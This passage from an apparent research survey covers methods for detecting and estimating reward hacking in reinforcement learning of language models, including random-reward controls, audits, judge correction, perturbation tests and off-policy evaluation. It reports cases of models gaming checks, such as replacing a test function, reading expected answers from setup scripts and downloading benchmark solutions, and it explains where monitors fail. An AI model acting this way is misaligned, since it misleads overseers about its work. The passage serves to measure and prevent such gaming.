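Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before random-reward training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run any. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. The training eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without further training.

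Their explanation for how noise could strengthen a habit involves clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.50 can move to between 0.40 and 0.60. A token that starts at 0.85 can fall only to 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore limits decreases but not increases in the probability of tokens the model already favours, so random pushes up and down no longer cancel.

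### Untrained models that scored too low

The gain also depends on how well researchers measured the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than the models' makers or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They suggest that the papers' evaluations used unsuitable answer formats, parsing rules, sampling temperatures or length limits. Training can then raise the score by adapting the model to these settings.

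Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before training in a standardised evaluation. Using that score as the baseline would cut the random-reward gain from 21.4 points to 6.5 and the correct-answer gain from 29.1 to 14.2. However, the trained models were scored under a different setup, and a better one might have raised their scores too. A fair test would score the model before and after training under the same good setup. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release weights and individual outputs so that others can do this.

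*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen's chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

A starting score that is measured too low distorts every gain calculated from it, but it doesn't affect the 7.7-point difference between the correct-answer and random-reward runs, which compares two trained models under one setup. Even a correct setup needs repeated measurements. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the same untrained model's accuracy on 120 competition problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26% across evaluations.

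### Later explanations of the random-reward gains

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark released later. When the researchers trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that random rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers.

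Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. They also calculated that clipping bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They propose instead that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

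*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea by giving two checkpoints of one OLMo model identical responses and identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average from one set of responses, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Chance in which responses were rewarded can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both checkpoints. The instruction in the prompt also mattered. When random tokens replaced the questions but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%.

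The choice of algorithm also matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the reward's gradient more faithfully, but changed considerably with GRPO and a related algorithm, PPO. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

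A random-reward control is useful even without an agreed explanation for why random rewards can raise scores, because its gains can't have come from information in the reward. The control has to use the same starting weights, prompts and algorithm as the main run, and it needs more than one seed, since a single seed could show a gain or a loss. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines as routine diagnostic controls, along with tests on several model families.

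### Matching compute and KL

Two training runs can produce different results because one was longer. The simplest control is to give both runs the same number of steps, prompts and sampled responses. The length of the final answers also matters, because a model that runs out of tokens gets no credit for unfinished reasoning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models at fixed token budgets. Where the starting model had enough tokens, training mainly made correct answers more consistent, and the trained models rarely solved problems that the starting models couldn't.

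Matching by KL compares checkpoints from two runs at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. It is useful when one run moved away from that policy faster, perhaps because its rewards were larger. If a proxy-trained policy and an oracle-trained one are both 10 nats from the start and the oracle-trained policy has higher true reward, speed doesn't explain the difference.

The danger is that the match can remove the hacking. In the coding experiment, attempts to replace the tests rose from 0.09% of answers to about 93%. That change alone requires a divergence of at least 6.3 nats:

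0.93 × log(0.93/0.0009) + 0.07 × log(0.07/0.9991) ≈ 6.3

If the loophole-free run ended at a KL divergence of only 3 nats from the initial model, the checkpoint at the same KL in the hacking run would come from before the exploit became common. The comparison would show little damage, even though the final model hacks most of the time. Researchers should therefore report the KL-matched result alongside the comparison at equal training steps, which includes any extra movement away from the initial model that the loophole caused.

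### Choosing controls on a limited budget

The best control removes the specific flaw under suspicion and changes nothing else. A practical order is:

1. Measure the frozen policy several times, under the best evaluation setup available. This requires no training.
2. If the flaw is known and removable, train without it.
3. If the flaw is unknown but the true reward is affordable for every training output, train an oracle.
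4. If neither is possible, use a random reward to test whether the proxy taught the model anything, or a format-only reward if layout is the likely shortcut.

Extra seeds are usually a better use of compute than extra kinds of control. If there is enough compute for six runs, three with the loophole and three without give some idea of the variation between runs, which six different arms with one seed each would not. KL matching can be done later, because it needs only saved checkpoints.

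A learned reward model usually has no loophole-free version. The same weights encode its errors and what it learned correctly, so the errors can't be deleted on their own. Retraining the model to remove one bias also changes how it scores other qualities, and can overcorrect, as some corrections for length did.

The nearest substitute for a run trained on the true reward is one trained on a stronger judge, such as Gao and colleagues' gold model or Mahmoud and colleagues' strong verifier. Comparison with such a run shows only how much is lost by using the weaker judge, and it misses any error that the two judges share. For a suspected shortcut, a run that rewards only the shortcut serves the same purpose as a format-only run. Singhal and Xu used a length-only reward in this way.

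## Estimating hacking when the true reward is mostly unobserved

Few teams can obtain the true reward for every output. A company training a coding model may have test results for millions of answers but expert judgments for only a few hundred. Test results alone can't show how much the model is hacking, however many there are, so the quality of the estimate depends mostly on how the company uses the expert judgments.

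### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove this for a pass/fail checker. They assume a training record that includes every prompt, answer and verdict, and the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at each step. The record still contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

Imagine two possible worlds. In one, every answer the checker accepts is right. In the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The checker, the starting weights and the random numbers are the same in both worlds. Training then proceeds as follows:

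1. Both runs draw the same prompt, and the model writes the same answer.
2. The checker returns the same verdict, because it is the same program and has no access to the truth.
3. The algorithm makes the same update, so the next step also starts from identical weights.

The two records therefore match at every step. A monitor whose only input is the record gives the same output in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the hacks in the second. Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because its detection rate in the second world still equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

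Knowing that hacks exist does not reveal which answers are hacks. If some accepted answers are right and others are wrong, reversing all their labels leaves the record unchanged, and both versions contain hacks. The monitor sees the same record, so it reaches the same conclusions in both versions. Its verdict on each answer is correct in one version and incorrect in the other, so in at least one version it errs on at least half of the accepted answers.

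The same swap shows why hacks can't be removed using the record alone, because an update that makes hacks rarer in one version makes correct answers rarer in the other. This applies to KL penalties too, although they do limit how far the hacking rate can move from the reference policy's rate. Moya and colleagues show that the two rates can differ by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the limit is 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats it is 100 points, which allows any hacking rate.

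The proofs assume that the checker stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer. Dropping the second assumption doesn't help, because it only adds more possibilities to rule out. The results also concern guarantees that hold whatever the truth is, so a monitor can succeed if someone supplies knowledge that rules out some of the possibilities. In the coding experiment where a model replaced the function run_tests(), a text search could find the tampering because the experimenters already knew that an honest solution didn't need to define that function. Any method for estimating hacking needs outside knowledge of this kind, either as correct labels or as an assumption about how hacks behave.

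### Auditing a random sample

An audit supplies the correct label for an accepted answer. If auditors choose n accepted answers at random and find that a fraction q are wrong, then q estimates the hacked share, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

With 200 audits and 60 wrong answers, q is 0.30 and the margin is 0.064. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

The uncertainty is larger for the spurious share of a gain. In the earlier pass/fail example, 57% of the proxy gain was spurious. If the hacked shares before and after training were each estimated from 200 audits, the margin of error on that 57% would be about 16 percentage points.

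Rare hacks are easy to miss. If 200 audits find none, the 95% upper limit on the hacked share is still about 1.5%, or roughly three divided by the number of audits.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes an audit of every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each pass alongside the reference solution and flagged 24 (4.8%) as hacks. In some, the agent had read the expected answer in a setup script, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's solution. Counting the flagged attempts as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

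A random audit of 50 of those passes would have had about an 8% chance of missing all 24 flagged passes. The flagged passes came from only 10 of the tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to share its loopholes, so 500 passes on 89 tasks provide less evidence about new tasks than passes on 500 different tasks would.

Auditing everything removes the sampling error but not the auditor's mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that audits have an error rate, unlike environments in which the experimenter plants an exploit that a program can detect with certainty. When hacks are rare, false alarms matter a great deal. For example, if a judge catches 80% of hacks but also flags 2% of honest passes, a flagged rate of 4.8% implies a true rate of

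(0.048 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 3.6%

If the judge flagged 4.8% of honest passes, the same result would be consistent with no hacking at all.

### Auditing suspicious outputs first

Auditors often start with outputs that look suspicious. This finds more hacks per audit, but the raw count then overstates the share of outputs that are hacked. To correct for this, auditors can count each hack as 1 divided by the probability that they would select that output.

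Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted answers look suspicious. Auditors check all 100 and find 60 hacks, then check a random 90 of the other 900 and find 9. Because they checked one in ten of the other answers, each of those 9 hacks counts as ten, and the estimated total is 60 + 90 = 150 hacks, or 15% of accepted answers. Without weighting, the estimate would be 69 hacks in 190 audits, or 36%. The weighting works only if every accepted answer has some chance of being audited.

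*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses the same idea to correct rewards during training. In one of its designs, a strong verifier checks each accepted answer with probability p. If acceptance earns a reward of a and a hack ought to earn c, a hack that the verifier catches receives

a + (c − a)/p

With a = 1.2, c = 0.2 and p = 0.25, that reward is −2.8. Three-quarters of hacks escape the check and keep 1.2, so the average reward for a hack is 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.2, as intended. But this makes the reward noisier, because identical hacks earn either 1.2 or −2.8.

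Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training. Their correction lowers the probability of the hacks that auditors found, but leaves out any part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

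They tried this on the digit-replacement task, where only 2.2% of answers were correct after ordinary training. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The task suited the method because the audit labels were exact and the main exploit was to copy a hint. A model with many unrelated exploits would be harder to correct, since making the audited hacks less likely might not affect the others.

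### Correcting a cheap judge with a few audits

A language-model judge can label every output cheaply, but with errors. A small random audit can measure the judge's average error and remove it from the total:

corrected share = judge's hack rate on all outputs + average of (auditor's label − judge's label)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 accepted answers as hacks, and auditors check another 200 chosen at random from the same policy's accepted answers. Both the judge and the auditors label an answer 1 if it is a hack and 0 otherwise.

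| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor finds a hack | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Auditor finds no hack | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The judge missed 20 hacks and wrongly flagged 4 honest answers, so it underestimates the share of hacks by (20 − 4)/200 = 8 percentage points. Adding these back gives a corrected share of 28%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the audited outputs are chosen at random.

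The margin depends on how much the judge's errors vary. The judge and the auditors disagree on 12% of the audited answers, so the variance of the error is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/10,000 + 0.1136/200) = 0.047

Combining the judge with the 200 audits gives an uncertainty of 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the audits alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 360 audits. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 audits, so running the judge on another million outputs would barely reduce it.

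The older Rogan–Gladen method uses the judge's error rates, as in the calculation that turned 4.8% into 3.6%. Here it gives about 27%, with a margin of roughly 6 points, which is hardly narrower than the margin without the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen method in large samples.

Methods based on error rates do not require the audited outputs to contain the same proportion of hacks as the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that its correction stays unbiased when the proportions differ, given a mild assumption about the judge. However, reusing the error rates from one audit for later checkpoints is risky when measuring reward hacking, because a policy under training may learn the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong. A fresh audit at each checkpoint avoids this problem.

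*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to comparisons between models and prompts. Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then use its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this could fail badly even when agreement was high. In one case, the judge's agreement with people was 0.81 (1 is perfect), but tests on its raw verdicts found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

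In a constructed example, a new prompt improves a model's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge therefore scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, although its agreement with human scores is 0.83. It ranks individual answers well, but its error differs systematically between the two versions. Reward hacking can produce the opposite result, where a policy learns to write longer answers and the judge's scores rise without a real improvement.

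Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and tuning the judge on separate data, since even informal adjustments to the judge after looking at the audited outputs make its error look too small. A formula shows how many audits the combined data are worth:

effective audits = m ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of audits, N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the auditors'. In the table, ρ² is about 0.5, so 200 audits with the judge are as informative as about 390 without it. This is more than 360 because the formula assumes a refined version of the method that also adjusts the judge's weight. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding a judge below 0.2. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search rankings, where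 people label single documents but the quality measure applies to a whole query.

### Does the score survive changes that should not matter?

Perturbation tests look for hacking without a correct label for each output. If an answer's score drops when someone turns its bullet points into paragraphs, the layout probably earned part of the score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make this into a procedure for language models:

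1. They make five versions of an answer with a different layout but the same content and nearly the same length.
2. They make five versions with the same layout but different wording, by paraphrasing the text or extracting its key information.
3. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed too much.
4. The judge scores every version. The format drop is the original score minus the average for the first five versions, and the content drop is the same calculation for the second five.
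5. They divide the format drop by the sum of the two drops and flag the answer if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.6.

Two of their examples received almost the same score from the judge but very different scores from people:

| Answer | Judge | People | Format drop | Content drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, with many bullets and headers | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Clear and concise | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

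The second answer's ratio is 0.08/0.23 = 0.35, so the test does not flag it. The first answer's ratio is 0.31/0.19 = 1.6, so the test flags it. This ratio is above 1, although Akter and colleagues say the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. The formula becomes unreliable when a drop is negative. If rewording had raised the first answer's score by 0.35 instead of 0.12, the ratio would have been negative and the test would not have flagged the answer.

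They report 74.2% precision (the share of flagged answers that people also judged to be gaming) and 78.6% recall (the share of gaming answers that the detector flagged) on 1,200 human-labelled examples. These figures are for three detectors combined, including the stress test. They can't be the overall average, because they are identical to the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, and the other seven are lower. The paper's comparison of detector combinations gives 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full set of detectors, which is more plausible. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694.

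Precision also depends on how common gaming is. About 17% of the examples involved gaming, and the figures imply the detectors flagged about 6% of honest answers. If only 2% of answers involved gaming and the error rates stayed the same, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

The test finds only exploits that depend on the feature it changes. On its own, it caught 76% of exploits that relied on format, but only 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of cases of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations. An invented citation is just as convincing to the judge in a paragraph as in a bulleted list. Another detector in the set caught 67% to 71% of these cases, but it tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, so it needs some human scores, which are scarce here.

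Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning agents in games and simulated robots. These figures are not good evidence for perturbation testing, because the paper doesn't describe any of the six detectors behind them as perturbing anything, and two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward directly. Shihab, Akter and Sharma had already reported the same percentages for the same six types of detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025).

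### Disagreement between reward models

Several reward models trained to predict the same preferences should agree on ordinary outputs. If a policy finds an output that fools just one of them, their scores will diverge. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this disagreement during training in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

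The table applies these rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Fools one model | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Fools all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The second output ranks above the honest one under the average, but below it under the other two rules. The last output ranks highest under all three, and its scores have zero variance, so disagreement provides no warning.

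Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n experiments with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They saw no overoptimisation with the lowest-score or variance rule, even after reversing a quarter of the training labels, but they did see it with the average on those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

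Moya and colleagues' five models shared the same data and pretrained network and differed only in the random seed. They trained every model on all the data because using less made each one worse. Giving each model separate data would make errors from mislabelled examples or gaps in the data more independent across models. It would not remove a bias that all the labellers share, such as a preference for confident answers. Models built on the same pretrained network may also make the same mistakes. Moya and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) as showing that ensembles can leave errors unresolved.

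Akter and colleagues tested disagreement between reward models as a detector and measured an F1 score of 0.687, compared with 0.734 for their combined method. An output with high disagreement is worth auditing, though it may only be unfamiliar, and low disagreement does not show that the score is right.

### Reusing logs from a frozen policy

A team may already have reliable marks for a large set of outputs from an older, frozen policy. Off-policy evaluation uses these logs to estimate how a new policy would perform without running it. Each logged output receives an importance weight:

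w = probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the frozen policy

If the frozen policy chooses an action 10% of the time and the new one chooses it 30% of the time, each logged example of that action gets a weight w of 3. In a game with several turns, w is the product of the weights for each turn. The estimated reward is the weighted average, Σ(w × reward) ÷ Σw. This works for both the proxy and the true reward, provided the logs include measurements of the true reward.

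The estimate is unreliable when a few outputs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

Four games with weights of 1 have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective sample size is 1.06, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one game. Researchers often divide the effective sample size by the number of logged games to get a fraction between 0 and 1.

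*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested whether a collapse in this fraction could reveal reward hacking. The frozen policy, trained mainly to solve the game, played 2,000 logged games and chose a random word 15% of the time so every word had some chance of appearing. The experimenter decided in advance to distrust any estimate with a fraction below 0.05, then compared the estimates with the average proxy rewards the policies earned when they actually played.

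| New policy | Effective sample size | Estimated proxy reward | Actual proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift (same goal, slightly different training settings) | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on a flawed proxy but did not hack | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse on both rewards | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Benign improver | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
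| Hacker that solves more words | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Higher proxy, true reward unchanged | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 |

Effective sample size did not reliably separate harmful policies from benign ones. It was 0.64 for benign drift and 0.00 for every certified hacker tested, but the benign improver, which had roughly doubled the true reward, scored 0.03 and failed the threshold, while the policy that had become worse on both rewards passed. The policy in the last row also scored 0.00, although it no longer counted as a hacker. It was originally labelled one because its true reward appeared to fall by 0.051, but the experimenter withdrew the label after two repetitions of its training with a less noisy evaluation gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002.

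These results make sense because effective sample size measures distance, which alone is not evidence of hacking. In a large sample, the effective sample size divided by the actual sample size is close to 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the same kind of divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalty, applied here to whole games.

The experimenter therefore compared a hacker with a benign policy at a similar distance. The experimenter adjusted the randomness of the benign-drift policy's choices so that its importance weights had nearly the same variance as those of the hacker that solved more words. The adjusted policy's true reward was higher than the frozen policy's. No benign policy matched the other two hackers, because one random enough to be as far away no longer played well.

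The comparison used six diagnostics, including the effective sample size, the largest weight and the share of the total weight in the top 1% of games. Three of them separated the two policies perfectly across 20 subsets of the logs. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and true reward than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. None met this requirement, though the effective sample size came closest, with a correlation with the gap of 0.44 in absolute value, below the required 0.50. The test was weak because the hacker's gap was itself estimated from the same collapsed weights.

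Another measure looked better. The experimenter calculated how often each new policy chose words that the frozen policy almost never chose except at random. The rate was at most 5% for the benign policies, 12% for both the policy that got worse and the policy whose true reward had not changed, and 15% to 16% for the hackers. However, the hackers' word choices came from their scripted teacher, and the experimenter did not test a hacker that uses familiar words or a good player that prefers unusual ones. Either could break the pattern.

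A high effective sample size does not rule out hacking either. Suppose a policy makes one choice per output and raises its use of an exploit from 10% to 30%, while its other choices keep the same relative frequencies. Its effective sample size is 1 ÷ (0.3²/0.1 + 0.7²/0.9) = 0.69, which is higher than the figure for benign drift. An evaluator could still detect this hack if the logs included the true reward, because its weighted average would fall, but if the logs contained only the proxy, the estimate would show an improvement.

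Long outputs make the method harder to use. If each choice multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05, the effective sample size is about 75% of the logged total after 6 choices but only about 0.006% after 200. Most language-model responses involve hundreds of choices, so even a modest change in the policy can make old logs useless for evaluating it. A collapse in effective sample size is a reason to collect new outputs from the policy and audit a random sample of them, even if no one suspects hacking.

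## Noise, flawed test setups and what a report should state

An experimenter who measures higher proxy reward and lower true reward after training may have found a hack or drawn an unlucky set of test tasks. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a case of an unlucky draw.

### A hacker that disappeared

The experimenter wanted a hacker that still won most of its games, so the scripted teacher collected tiles for four turns and then tried to win. The student trained on this teacher solved 76.7% of its words. Compared with the starting policy, its proxy reward was much higher, at 0.547, and its true reward was 0.051 lower, so it passed the gate for certifying hackers.

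The experimenter then found a fault in the evaluation. Every policy's test began from the same random seed, which should have produced the same secret words. But the program used one random number generator both to pick the secret words and to sample the guesses. If one policy solved the first word in three guesses and another took five, the second used two more random numbers, and the two policies could get different words from then on. The experimenter fixed this by drawing the list of words separately.

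The experimenter could not test the same policy again because its weights no longer existed. The cloud storage had been almost full and had saved only the small files. The experimenter therefore trained the policy twice more from the same recipe.

| Training run | Secret words | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | Could differ between policies | −0.051 |
| Second | Same for every policy | −0.002 |
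| Third | Same for every policy | +0.002 |

The experimenter withdrew the certification and blamed the noisy evaluation. That explanation is plausible, but the reruns changed both the evaluation and the trained weights. Without the original weights, nobody can tell whether the first policy happened to be tested on hard words or came from an unlucky training run.

The experimenter looked for a larger effect instead of repeating the recipe until another student passed. A teacher that collected tiles for five turns produced a student whose true reward fell by 0.119. A compromise between four and five turns produced the hacker that solves more words but more slowly, with a fall of 0.038. This fall is smaller than the one that disappeared, and it comes from a single training run. If the change in true reward on one word has a standard deviation of about 0.3, which seems reasonable given the published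 averages, the 95% margin of error over 200 words is about 0.042. The fall in this hacker's true reward could therefore be due to chance, although the rise in its proxy reward is too large for that.

### Why passing a noisy gate exaggerates an effect

If the standard error of a measured change in true reward is 0.025, and an experimenter tests many policies whose true reward has not changed, half of them will appear to have got worse. Only about 2% will show a fall of at least 0.05, but the average measured fall among those will be 0.059, entirely because of noise. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer policies as reward hacking, but exaggerates the effect more in those it flags.

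Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies it in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Under the paper's model, if the candidates are equally good and the measurement errors are independent, the highest of four measurements is on average 1.03 standard errors too high, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 too high. The lowest is too low by the same amount, so an experimenter who tries 16 harmless policies should expect the worst to show a fall of about 0.044.

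In one set of experiments, the final instructions scored higher on the questions used to select them than on fresh questions. The gap was 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points because the sample was small.

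An experimenter can also test the gate for false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison between two samples from the same model, where any difference detected is a false alarm. Running a hacking gate on two samples from the starting policy would show how often it detects hacking by chance.

### Scoring both policies on the same tasks

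Part of the noise comes from the difficulty of the tasks. If both policies attempt the same tasks, much of this cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between policies A and B:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two policies' scores across tasks. With 400 pass/fail tasks and pass rates near 50%, each policy's pass rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

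| Correlation between scores | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different tasks) | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so testing both policies on the same 400 tasks is as informative as testing each on its own set of 800. (Miller's worked example puts this reduction at one-third, but the formula gives one-half.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests. The correlation between a trained policy and its starting policy may well be higher.

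Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the policies' own answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. If the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In the corrected Wordle evaluation, each policy played each word once and sampled its own guesses, so several games per word would have made the comparison more precise.

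The same idea applies to the proxy gap. An experimenter can calculate the change in proxy reward minus the change in true reward for each prompt, then take the standard error of those differences. This accounts for all the correlations.

### Variation between training runs

More test tasks give a better measurement of one trained policy, but they don't show what another run of the same recipe would produce. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their random seed. Their scores differed by 4.0 points on one benchmark and by at most 2.1 on the others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated fine-tuning with new seeds produced variation roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. Fixing the seed does not always remove this variation, because some training software gives slightly different results each time, as *Extending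 MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes.

Suppose the test tasks contribute a standard error of 1 point to a comparison and training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Comparison | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One trained policy against its frozen starting policy | 2.2 |
| The same, with four times as many test tasks | 2.1 |
| The average of four trained policies against the starting policy | 1.4 |
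| One trained policy against one control run | 3.0 |

Quadrupling the test tasks barely reduces the error, while using four training runs cuts it by more than a third. The comparison with a control run is the noisiest because both sides vary from run to run. It is more informative than a comparison with a frozen policy, but it needs more seeds.

However, extra seeds can't replace extra tasks. Wang points out that repeated runs on one fixed set of questions don't reveal whether those questions happened to favour one side. A smooth training curve has the same limitation, because every point on it comes from the same questions.

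Comparing many policies also makes false differences more likely. Six policies make 15 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% level would be 54%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, concludes that such rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

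### Choosing and judging a checkpoint

Choosing the best checkpoint from a run also means selecting among noisy measurements. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, split the test questions for 75 fine-tuning runs into halves and picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half. The selected checkpoints beat the final ones by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent advantage was luck.

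Picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark can also change comparisons in reinforcement learning. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that doing this, instead of using one checkpoint at a fixed budget, raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. Some of the increase may be real, since runs peak at different times.

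Measurement noise can make a model appear to get worse during training when it hasn't. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each is scored with an independent measurement error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the last one on average. An experimenter who measures the drop from the peak will then report overoptimisation that didn't occur. Measuring the peak and final checkpoints again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

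### An experiment with no honest way to succeed

Large samples and many seeds don't help if the experiment gives the policy no honest way to improve. This may be what happened in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised human approval much more than correctness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the study's question-answering experiment. In this task, a language model gets a story, a question and two possible answers, then chooses an answer and argues for it. A reward model scores the argument.

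Chandna and colleagues went through the code and found two problems:

- The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but had no means of checking it.
- The policy received only the beginning of the story. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be settled from the shortened one.

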